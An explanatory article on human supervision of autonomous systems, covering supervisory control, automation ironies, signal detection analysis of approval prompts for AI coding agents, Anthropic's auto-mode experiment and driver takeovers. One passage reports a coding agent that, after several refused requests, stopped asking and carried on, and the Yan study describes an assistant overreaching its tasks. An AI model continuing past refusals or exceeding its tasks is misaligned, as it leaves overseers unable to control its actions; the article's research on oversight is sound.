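# Human supervision of autonomous systems whose outputs people cannot fully control or check

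## What it means to supervise outputs one cannot fully control

Human supervision of autonomous systems is the work people do to stay responsible for machines that run mostly by themselves. In a chemical plant, automatic controllers hold the temperature while someone in the control room watches the displays. On an airliner, the autopilot flies while the pilots stand ready to take over. In a hospital, a program marks suspect regions on a head scan and a radiologist decides what to do about them. Engineers have studied such jobs for about half a century, mostly under the name "supervisory control". Lawyers and AI researchers now call much the same thing "human oversight".

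An output here is anything a system produces that has an effect: a decision, a text, a command or a movement. The supervisor is the person whose job is to approve, watch, stop or correct those outputs. The job would be straightforward if the supervisor could always stop or change an output before it took effect, and always tell whether it was right. Often the supervisor can do only one of these, and the job differs depending on which.

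Limited control means that the supervisor cannot shape, stop or undo some outputs before they take effect. For example, a car might swerve by itself to avoid an obstacle, in a manoeuvre that lasts half a second. The person behind the wheel may see that the swerve was a mistake, since the car is now in the oncoming lane, but the manoeuvre is over before she can move her hands.

Limited checkability means that the supervisor lacks the time or knowledge to judge whether an output is right. Suppose a hospital administrator receives a machine-written summary of drug interactions for a rare disease. She decides when to release it and can hold it back for a week, but the delay alone does not enable her to judge whether a dose it lists is safe.

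The two limits need different remedies, because a better stop button would not help the administrator and a clearer explanation of the swerve would not help the driver. The limits can also make each other worse. If an output takes effect in a minute but takes an hour to judge, the supervisor has no grounds for pressing the stop button in time, even if the button works.

### Where the limits come from

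Speed is the most obvious reason people cannot fully control autonomous systems. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that direct supervision is impossible because these systems act faster than people react and reach decisions that people struggle to understand. This is true of a swerving car, but it is too strong as a general claim, because many automated outputs wait in a queue for hours.

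A high volume of outputs causes similar problems even when the system produces each one slowly. Opacity is a separate problem, in which the supervisor sees the output but not how the system arrived at it. This is common with systems that learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules. Opacity matters less when the result is easy to verify. For example, a dispatcher who cannot follow how a program chose a route can still see that a bridge on it is closed.

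The remaining cause is a lack of expertise or of ground truth, the correct answer to compare the output with. The administrator lacks expertise that a pharmacologist has. When a system forecasts whether a prisoner will reoffend, nobody, expert or not, has the answer on the day of the decision. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note an awkward version of this problem in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Organisations often adopt AI systems in the hope of outperforming human experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch the systems' errors.

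Volume is the easiest of these causes to quantify. If a system produces 600 outputs an hour and a careful check takes 3 minutes, checking everything takes 600 × 3 = 1,800 minutes of work every hour, which requires 30 people working without breaks. The number of people needed is the outputs per hour times the minutes per check, divided by 60.

Suppose the organisation employs two reviewers. If they look at everything, they have 7,200 seconds between them for 600 outputs, or 12 seconds each, a fifteenth of the time a careful check takes. If they spend the full 3 minutes on each output, they get through 40, under 7% of the total, and the other 560 take effect without anyone having looked at them. The 12-second option may well be the worse arrangement, even though its records look better because they show that a person approved every output.

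Better tools might shorten the check. Sterz and colleagues suggest software that preselects which outputs a person needs to see. In hiring, it could leave out applicants whom the system had evaluated in an obviously fair way. But the preselection is also an automated output, so somebody has to know how often it leaves out cases that a person should have seen.

### Supervisory control and the division of work

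The engineer Thomas Sheridan did most to describe the supervisor's job in technical terms. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) quotes his strict definition, in which a person intermittently gives a computer subgoals and receives feedback, while the computer runs a continuous control loop through its own sensors and actuators. For example, a person tells an undersea robot to go to a valve and hold its depth. The robot's computer adjusts the thrusters many times a second, and the person checks on it now and then.

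The supervisor is outside the fast control loop by design. Sheridan gave the role five parts: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. Only monitoring and intervening need to happen while the system runs. This helps a supervisor with limited control, who can plan and teach before events move too fast.

In *Supervisory Control Systems*, a 1983 chapter for the US National Research Council, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues found supervisory jobs in nuclear plants, ships, urban transit and the monitoring of hospital patients. They observed that decisions in these jobs can have very serious consequences, and that doing the work well requires absorbing a lot of information quickly.

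In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-level scale, still cited today, for how much of the work a computer does. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to handing it over to the computer for execution. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level 7 it does the job and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. If the supervisor is distracted, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

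A single number hides a lot, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. With the head-scan program as the example, they are:

- information acquisition, which is taking in the scan;
- information analysis, which is estimating the probability of a bleed;
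- decision and action selection, which is choosing the patient whom a radiologist should see next;
- action implementation, which is moving that patient to the top of the list.

A hospital might automate much of the analysis, leave the last stage to a person, and truthfully report that a human takes the final action. If that person sees only a probability and never the scan, she has control but very little means of checking the analysis. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation first by how they affect the person's mental workload, complacency, skills and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next), and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

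The levels have held up better as a vocabulary than as a theory. Tsamados and colleagues complain that there is no proper guidance for applying the scale to different settings, and report that even its originators now regard it less highly. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how people behave in complex systems, so their predictions may not match what is observed.

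Tsamados and colleagues go further and doubt that supervisory control suits foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. People steer these models through conversation, with frequent and varied instructions, which fits badly with a fixed division of tasks. The researchers would rather treat person and machine as a team. That describes a chat session fairly well, but not a program that someone gives a goal and leaves to run for hours, which looks a lot like Sheridan's undersea robot.

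Policy documents mostly use a looser set of terms, which *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) sets out. A person in the loop influences every decision the system makes, which creates a bottleneck. A person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when necessary, as when one worker oversees several assembly robots. When the person is out of the loop, the system acts alone, as when a car overrides the driver to prevent a collision. People can still be in command of such a system by setting the conditions under which it may operate.

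These terms describe the person's position, not what she can do there. Methnani and colleagues stress that someone may be present but have too little information to act on, or control only a minor part of the causal chain. The two supervisors with 12 seconds per output count as in the loop under the definition.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why the job is hard, deals mainly with process plants. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can, and their own errors then become a source of trouble in the plant. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection to which nobody has given much thought, but usually they amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

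Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced controller brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so after a long period of monitoring the expert may be a beginner again. She will also be taking over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Knowledge of the process fades in the same way. She also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Manual controllers used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has just been called in by an alarm does not have it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual controllers, which the next generation would never acquire.

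People also struggle to monitor a system for long. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes require a written log to keep people attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

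Her most serious irony is that the owners of a plant install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is doing the job. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose answer they should accept when the two disagree. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

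This argument draws on other people's studies, and the impossibility is narrower than the quotation suggests. It applies to a person who must check a decision by redoing it at the machine's pace, with worse judgement than the machine's. If any of those conditions changes, the task may become possible. Some results are far easier to verify than to produce, and Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people did catch automated systems' errors.

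Bainbridge argued that if a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can recover the situation. She saw no role for a person in failures that unfold within a few seconds. Those need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

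Good performance also leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A radiologist shows this bias by passing over a bleed that is visible on the scan because the program marked the scan as clear. The administrator with the drug summary faces limited checkability instead. Nothing within her reach contradicts the text, so telling her to be more vigilant would be useless. Automation bias is not simply laziness, because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks when a system works reliably. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness.

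### What a supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, argue that a supervisor must meet four conditions for supervision to reduce risk.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the supervisor can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button does not provide causal power, nor does an objection that everyone routinely ignores. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander,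 even a conscientious supervisor lacks self-control in this sense. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an admissions system and marks down highly ranked applicants of colour lacks such intentions, even if he satisfies every other condition.

Time pressure can leave a supervisor without epistemic access, like the administrator, and without causal power, like the driver in the swerving car. A supervisor with a few seconds' warning may not have time to understand what is wrong, and nobody can press an override that is available for only a split second.

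On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is uncomfortable for employers, because a supervisor who could not have known about a harm, or could not have stopped it, was not morally responsible for it, even if her job description assigns her that responsibility. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal test. The account's weak point is that its definitions rely heavily on the word "sufficient" and leave open how much power and knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as deliberate, because different settings demand different amounts. The conditions are useful for finding out what a supervisor lacks, but they cannot certify that an arrangement is safe.

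*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead measures effectiveness by results, namely whether oversight makes harms less likely and less severe. A supervisor could meet all four conditions and still have a poor record by that standard. The paper was written partly in response to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It describes two basic activities, monitoring and intervening, and treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the supervisor has to tell bad outputs from good ones on uncertain evidence. It also divides the work among at least three layers, so that no single person has to do all of it.

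Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, such as when a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's machine-written report. In systemic oversight, people review many cases and change the system or the work around it. For example, a designer might notice a model's accuracy drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, such as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

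The layers matter because some faults do not show in any single output. Unfair treatment of a group, for example, may become clear only across a month of decisions. The layers also give supervisors more time, since a person reviewing a month of results does not have to keep pace with the machine. But systemic work protects future patients and does not help a patient whose incorrect report has already gone out.

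Gaube and colleagues tried a planning template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This shows that the template is useful for thinking about risks, but not that it prevents harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and that guardrails may be needed before deployment.

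In practice organisations supervise in five main ways, and often combine them:

- The system stops at an approval step and waits for the supervisor's yes or no before an output takes effect.
- The system acts on its own while the supervisor watches and takes over if it fails.
- Many systems work by themselves and send requests to one supervisor when they need a decision or help.
- People fix operating limits in advance, along with a fallback, such as stopping, for when the system reaches them.
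- The supervisor checks a sample of outputs, tests the system with known cases and follows up results, then uses the findings to correct it.

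## Approving each output before it takes effect

In principle, an approval step solves the problem of limited control, since nothing takes effect without the supervisor's consent. But it doesn't make the outputs easier to check, because she still has to judge each one from whatever the system shows her.

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI coding agents, which are programs that write software and can run commands, change files and fetch material from the internet on a developer's computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026 and found approval steps in 15 of them. The AI company Anthropic, which sells one of these systems, Claude Code, has published figures on how people answer Claude Code's approval prompts.

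### From the prompt to the refusal

Suppose a developer asks an agent to reorganise a program's login code. Wang and colleagues note that a job like this can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file the agent tries to write and each command it tries to run. Each prompt shows her the command or the file name, and she has to work out what would happen if she approved it and whether she wants that. She may lack information she needs, such as whether anyone has backed up the folder that a command would delete.

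A person asked to approve an action can usually answer yes, no, or "always allow". Choosing "always allow" prevents further prompts of the same kind, but Wang and colleagues warn that it silently widens what the agent may do. Approving a single action can also go wrong. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer described approving an action with one expectation and watching the agent do something different.

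A refusal stops one action, and the agent then normally looks for another way to finish the job, which is often what the developer wants. But the same interviewee described refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want prompts that let people say whether they are refusing a single action, such as reading a password file, or any approach that requires the password.

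A supervisor who cannot express the second kind of refusal may have to keep rejecting variations on the same idea, which makes it tempting to approve one.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A person approving outputs can mistakenly let bad ones through or refuse good ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, measures both kinds of error together. Gaube and colleagues apply it to monitoring in general, and it fits an approval step particularly well because the reviewer approves or refuses every output.

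In signal detection theory, refusing a bad output is a hit, approving a bad output is a miss, and refusing a good output is a false alarm. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* gives a short account of the theory, which assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the supervisor. Bad outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the ranges overlap, so no threshold separates good from bad perfectly. The supervisor refuses any output that arouses more suspicion than her threshold, which is called her criterion.

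Two formulas, which appear for instance in the neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, separate how well she discriminates from how readily she objects:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how much more suspicion bad outputs arouse than good ones, on average. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is zero for a reviewer who favors neither approving nor objecting, and positive for one who needs a lot of evidence before objecting.

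Take a supervisor who refuses 84% of bad outputs and 16% of good ones. Her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and her c is 0. A colleague refuses only 50% of the bad outputs but also just 2.3% of the good ones, so his d′ is 0 − (−2) = 2 and his c is 1. He misses about three times as many bad outputs as she does, yet he is exactly as good at telling bad from good. Training him to recognise bad outputs would be aimed at the wrong problem. (These sums assume that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width, which real data only approximate.)

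Telling a supervisor to be more careful mostly moves the criterion, which produces more hits but also more false alarms. Getting more hits without more false alarms requires raising d′, for example by giving the supervisor better information.

### Rare faults

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people are much worse at finding targets in images when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect can be far larger when targets are extremely rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27%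 of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Even experts miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave expert mammographers the same cancers under two conditions. The experts missed 30% in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common, according to the trade report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

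Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. The experiments in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* support the view that rarity mainly shifts the criterion, with only a very small change in sensitivity. On this view, people have learned that the answer is nearly always "nothing there" and want strong evidence before saying otherwise. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and blame drifting attention instead. The two explanations are hard to separate in the data, because someone who answers "nothing there" whenever her mind wanders will have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and the formulas will count part of that as a stricter criterion.

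The obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes a later project in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only remedy that improved detection was an occasional burst of images with frequent targets and feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise describes the effect as stubborn. Planting known faults among real outputs is a related idea, but it is mainly used to measure supervision.

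Reading a command is different from searching an X-ray image, so these percentages will not carry over to approval prompts. But a developer who has seen a hundred harmless commands in a row is in much the same position as the baggage screener, and the prompts also interrupt her own work.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making individual approval the default for most Claude Code subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a separate automatic check now reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. To justify the change, the company reported an experiment on how well people do this review themselves.

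A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a study. The testers knew that it was about coding and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused an agent's requests. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

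The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of them (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and let through only 6 that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's block rate stayed level.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the alternative, and it published the figures without peer review, in its announcement of that alternative. The setting was also artificial. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and any who realised they were in a sandbox had some reason to approve a destructive command. Knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful. These factors are unlikely to account for the difference between 13.6% and 89%, but the 13.6% figure could easily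 be different for developers protecting their own work.

The announcement also leaves out the automatic check's false-alarm rate in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but this figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks. So nobody outside the company can calculate d′ for the automatic check and compare it with the people's.

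The decline from 17% to 5% also needs careful interpretation because each tester saw only one dangerous command. It compares testers who saw the command early with other testers who saw it late. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but people who get through 50 prompts in a session may also be the ones who click fastest.

Anthropic also measured harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, the sample contains only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

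In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The same users do object to some things, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. At some point, 62% of users have either switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### What the figures imply about people

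The experiment has no false-alarm rate for people either, but ordinary use offers a rough substitute. If people approve 97% of prompts and nearly all prompts are harmless, they refuse about 3% of harmless commands. Then:

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

c = −½ [−1.10 + (−1.88)] ≈ 1.5

This d′ estimate is only an indication, because the two rates come from different groups, paid testers and everyday users. It is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Salerno and colleagues cite another approval rate for Claude Code, 93%, and using the corresponding 7% refusal rate lowers d′ to about 0.4.

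With a d′ of 0.8, a supervisor who moved to a neutral criterion would catch about 65% of dangerous commands but also refuse about 35% of routine ones. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, she would refuse more than 500 harmless commands for each dangerous one she caught, and no developer would tolerate that for long. When prompts contain so little information, approving most of them is fairly sensible, at least as long as the rare disaster does not do too much damage.

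In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had participants without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks participants had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a response bias (c) of about 0.7.

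These people distinguished faulty actions from acceptable ones much better than the coding testers seem to have done, and they objected more readily. But their task was easier. There were only 18 prompts, each describing an action in everyday language with the recipient or the amount of money, and more than a third of the actions were faulty. The experimenter also decided which actions counted as "overreach". Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

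One option is to use both safeguards, with a person approving whatever the automatic check lets through. In Anthropic's figures, the check caught 937 of 1,053 commands, or 89.0%, and people caught 6 that it had missed. Together they would catch an estimated 943, or 89.6%.

The check and people missed the same commands more often than expected by chance. The check missed 116 commands. At their overall rate of 13.6%, people would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught 6. Whatever made a command slip past the check seems to have made it harder for people to catch too. In real use, the supervisor might also know that each command had already passed a check, which is unlikely to make her more suspicious.

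Wang and colleagues argue that people are still indispensable. A user's instructions are often vague, and only she may know the facts that determine whether an action is acceptable, in which case no model, however capable, can supply them. An attacker who can mislead the agent might also mislead a second model that checks it. They also point out that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 systems left the safety of actions to a model alone. Claude Code's new default comes close, but it goes back to asking the person after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

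The argument about private knowledge is a good one, and the 1,053-person experiment hardly tests it. A clearly dangerous command is dangerous whoever the user is, so a person's knowledge matters more when the action would be fine for someone else, as with the lounge pass. Yan also cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some cases when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

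### Developers' own accounts

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

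About three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it depends on dangerous requests looking dangerous and on the person still reading closely enough to notice.

Salerno and colleagues warn, based on the interviews, that people click yes because they are tired or have a deadline, as well as because they agree. Past approvals may therefore mainly reflect how busy a user was, and a tool that learns from them could misjudge what she wants.

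Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and asked separately about reviewing the agent's code and approving its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 64 (61%) also said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

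The distinction matters because some harm never appears in the code. An agent can delete data by running a command, or expose passwords by reading the file that contains them, and a developer who checks only the finished program would find nothing wrong.

Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It seems unlikely that hearing about problems makes people careless. Perhaps heavy users hear about more problems and also get into the habit of approving quickly, in ways the adjustment did not capture. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review actions less closely before approving them.

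The survey's results are self-reports from volunteers. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, careless answers and apparent bots, and they do not claim that the sample represents developers in general. Respondents probably overstate how carefully they read. The survey is better evidence that the two habits are separate than of how common either is.

### Asking less often

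If approval prompts tire people out, the simplest remedy is to ask for approval only when an output is risky. This should also make faults less rare among the outputs people review.

Yan's experiment tested this with a second group of 44 people, for whom a model had sorted the 18 actions in advance. The model let 8 go ahead and sent 10 to the participant, including all seven that overreached. So 70% of the prompts this group saw were for overreaching actions, compared with 39% for the people asked about every action. The second group still blocked slightly less overreach, 53.9% against 59.6%. The study's other comparisons have margins of roughly 12 points either way, which suggests that sorting made no detectable difference to protection. Sorting did cut the average time from 142 to 120 seconds.

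The test made sorting look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the model missed none of the seven bad actions. Any sorter in real use will let some bad actions through, and no supervisor will see them.

A third group of 35 people set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them for approval, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They saw fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, and they were more permissive.

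Anthropic's figures also suggest a limit to how much reducing the number of prompts can improve detection. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline over a session, people who had seen few prompts still caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Reducing the number of prompts is worthwhile because it wastes less of people's time, but it has not yet made them good at spotting dangerous commands.

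### Showing effects instead of commands

A better prompt might raise sensitivity itself. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should say whether an action can be undone and how, because deleting a file that is easy to restore is less serious than permanently changing the system. An irreversible action could require a second confirmation.

Some indirect evidence supports this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what changed in a file, less often approved four sensitive kinds of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. A diff gives people something concrete to look at. But careful people may also be more inclined to inspect diffs, and a survey cannot show whether the carefulness or the habit of inspecting diffs came first.

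Anthropic similarly improved its automatic check by giving it more context, such as whether a destination for code is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In adversarial tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The same command can be routine or disastrous depending on such facts, and there is no reason to keep them from the human supervisor. However, none of these studies measured how much they would help her.

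Clearer and more detailed prompts would probably not be enough to stop people from approving actions they should reject. The prompts in Yan's experiment already described consequences in plain words, and people still approved 40% of the overreaching actions. More detail also takes longer to read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are short of time, they are tired or there is too much of it.

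### Approving the plan

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans in a way that they do not engage with single commands. A plan comes once and says in ordinary language what the agent is going to do. It also raises a question that the supervisor is well placed to answer, namely whether this is what she wanted. Wu and colleagues found that developers most often step in because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. (Stepping in while an agent runs is a different form of supervision from approval, and experienced users seem to move towards it.)

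Still, the rejection rate does not measure how reliably people catch bad plans. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, or people may reject a sound plan because they prefer another. Anthropic does not say how many bad plans its users approved. Approving a plan also does not cover the commands the agent chooses later, so an agent can still empty the wrong folder while carrying out a sound plan to tidy one.

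### Making people think first

Designers can also try to change how the supervisor reaches her decision. A cognitive forcing function is a feature of the screen or procedure that makes a person reason before she can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. One asked people to decide before they saw the AI's answer, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

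The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation followed it in 64% of cases. With cognitive forcing, this fell to 48%, and correct choices of the ingredient to replace rose from 8% to 27%.

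That is an improvement, but people who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost because of the bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people did not perform significantly differently with forcing than with immediate explanations. They also found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted the AI more generally did worse on the questions it got wrong.

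This technique is harder to use when approving the actions of a busy agent. The AI in the meal task was wrong a quarter of the time, so thinking often helped. But a 30-second wait before each of 50 harmless commands would take 25 minutes, and a supervisor who has to work out every answer first gains little from automating the work. The technique makes more sense for a few consequential approvals, such as approving a plan.

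*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) raised the question of whether cognitive forcing functions work on longer text that people create with AI help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested them on plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

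People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and significantly fewer than those who answered the what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from the control group once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Doing both exercises was no better. The paper recommends the assumptions exercise, which may well be the best of the three, but the experiment does not show that it works better than no exercise.

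Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted more faulty plans than any other group. An organisation that chose its approval screen by asking supervisors which version they liked could easily pick the one that leads them to approve the most faulty plans.

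## Watching a system and taking over when it fails

A supervisor who watches a system instead of approving each action avoids answering hundreds of harmless requests, but she has to notice the one failure and take over in time. If she isn't paying attention, the system keeps running and any faulty output takes effect, whereas an unanswered approval prompt would have held up the work.

Most of the measurements come from cars, where researchers can time each step to a fraction of a second. Engineers grade driving automation on a six-level scale from the standards body SAE. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. A Level 3 car lets the driver look away and signals her to take over when it reaches a situation it cannot handle.

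### Where the seconds go

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h, about 28 metres a second, and sounds a takeover request 7 seconds before its lane ends at roadworks. The driver first has to notice the request, which may mean looking up from a film. She then has to understand the situation, including how close the barrier is and whether the next lane is free. She decides whether to brake or change lanes, moves her hands and feet to the controls, and uses them. Finally, she has to regain stable control, since a hard pull on the wheel can leave the car swinging in its lane.

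She has to do all of this within the same 7 seconds, or about 195 metres. If she takes 3 seconds to notice and understand the problem, she has already travelled more than 80 metres. Starting late also leaves her with worse options, because a gentle lane change that was possible with 5 seconds left may be impossible with 2.

The steps overlap in practice, and a startled driver may grab the wheel before she knows what is wrong. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on takeovers. They report that the time people need to get physically ready to drive varies little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

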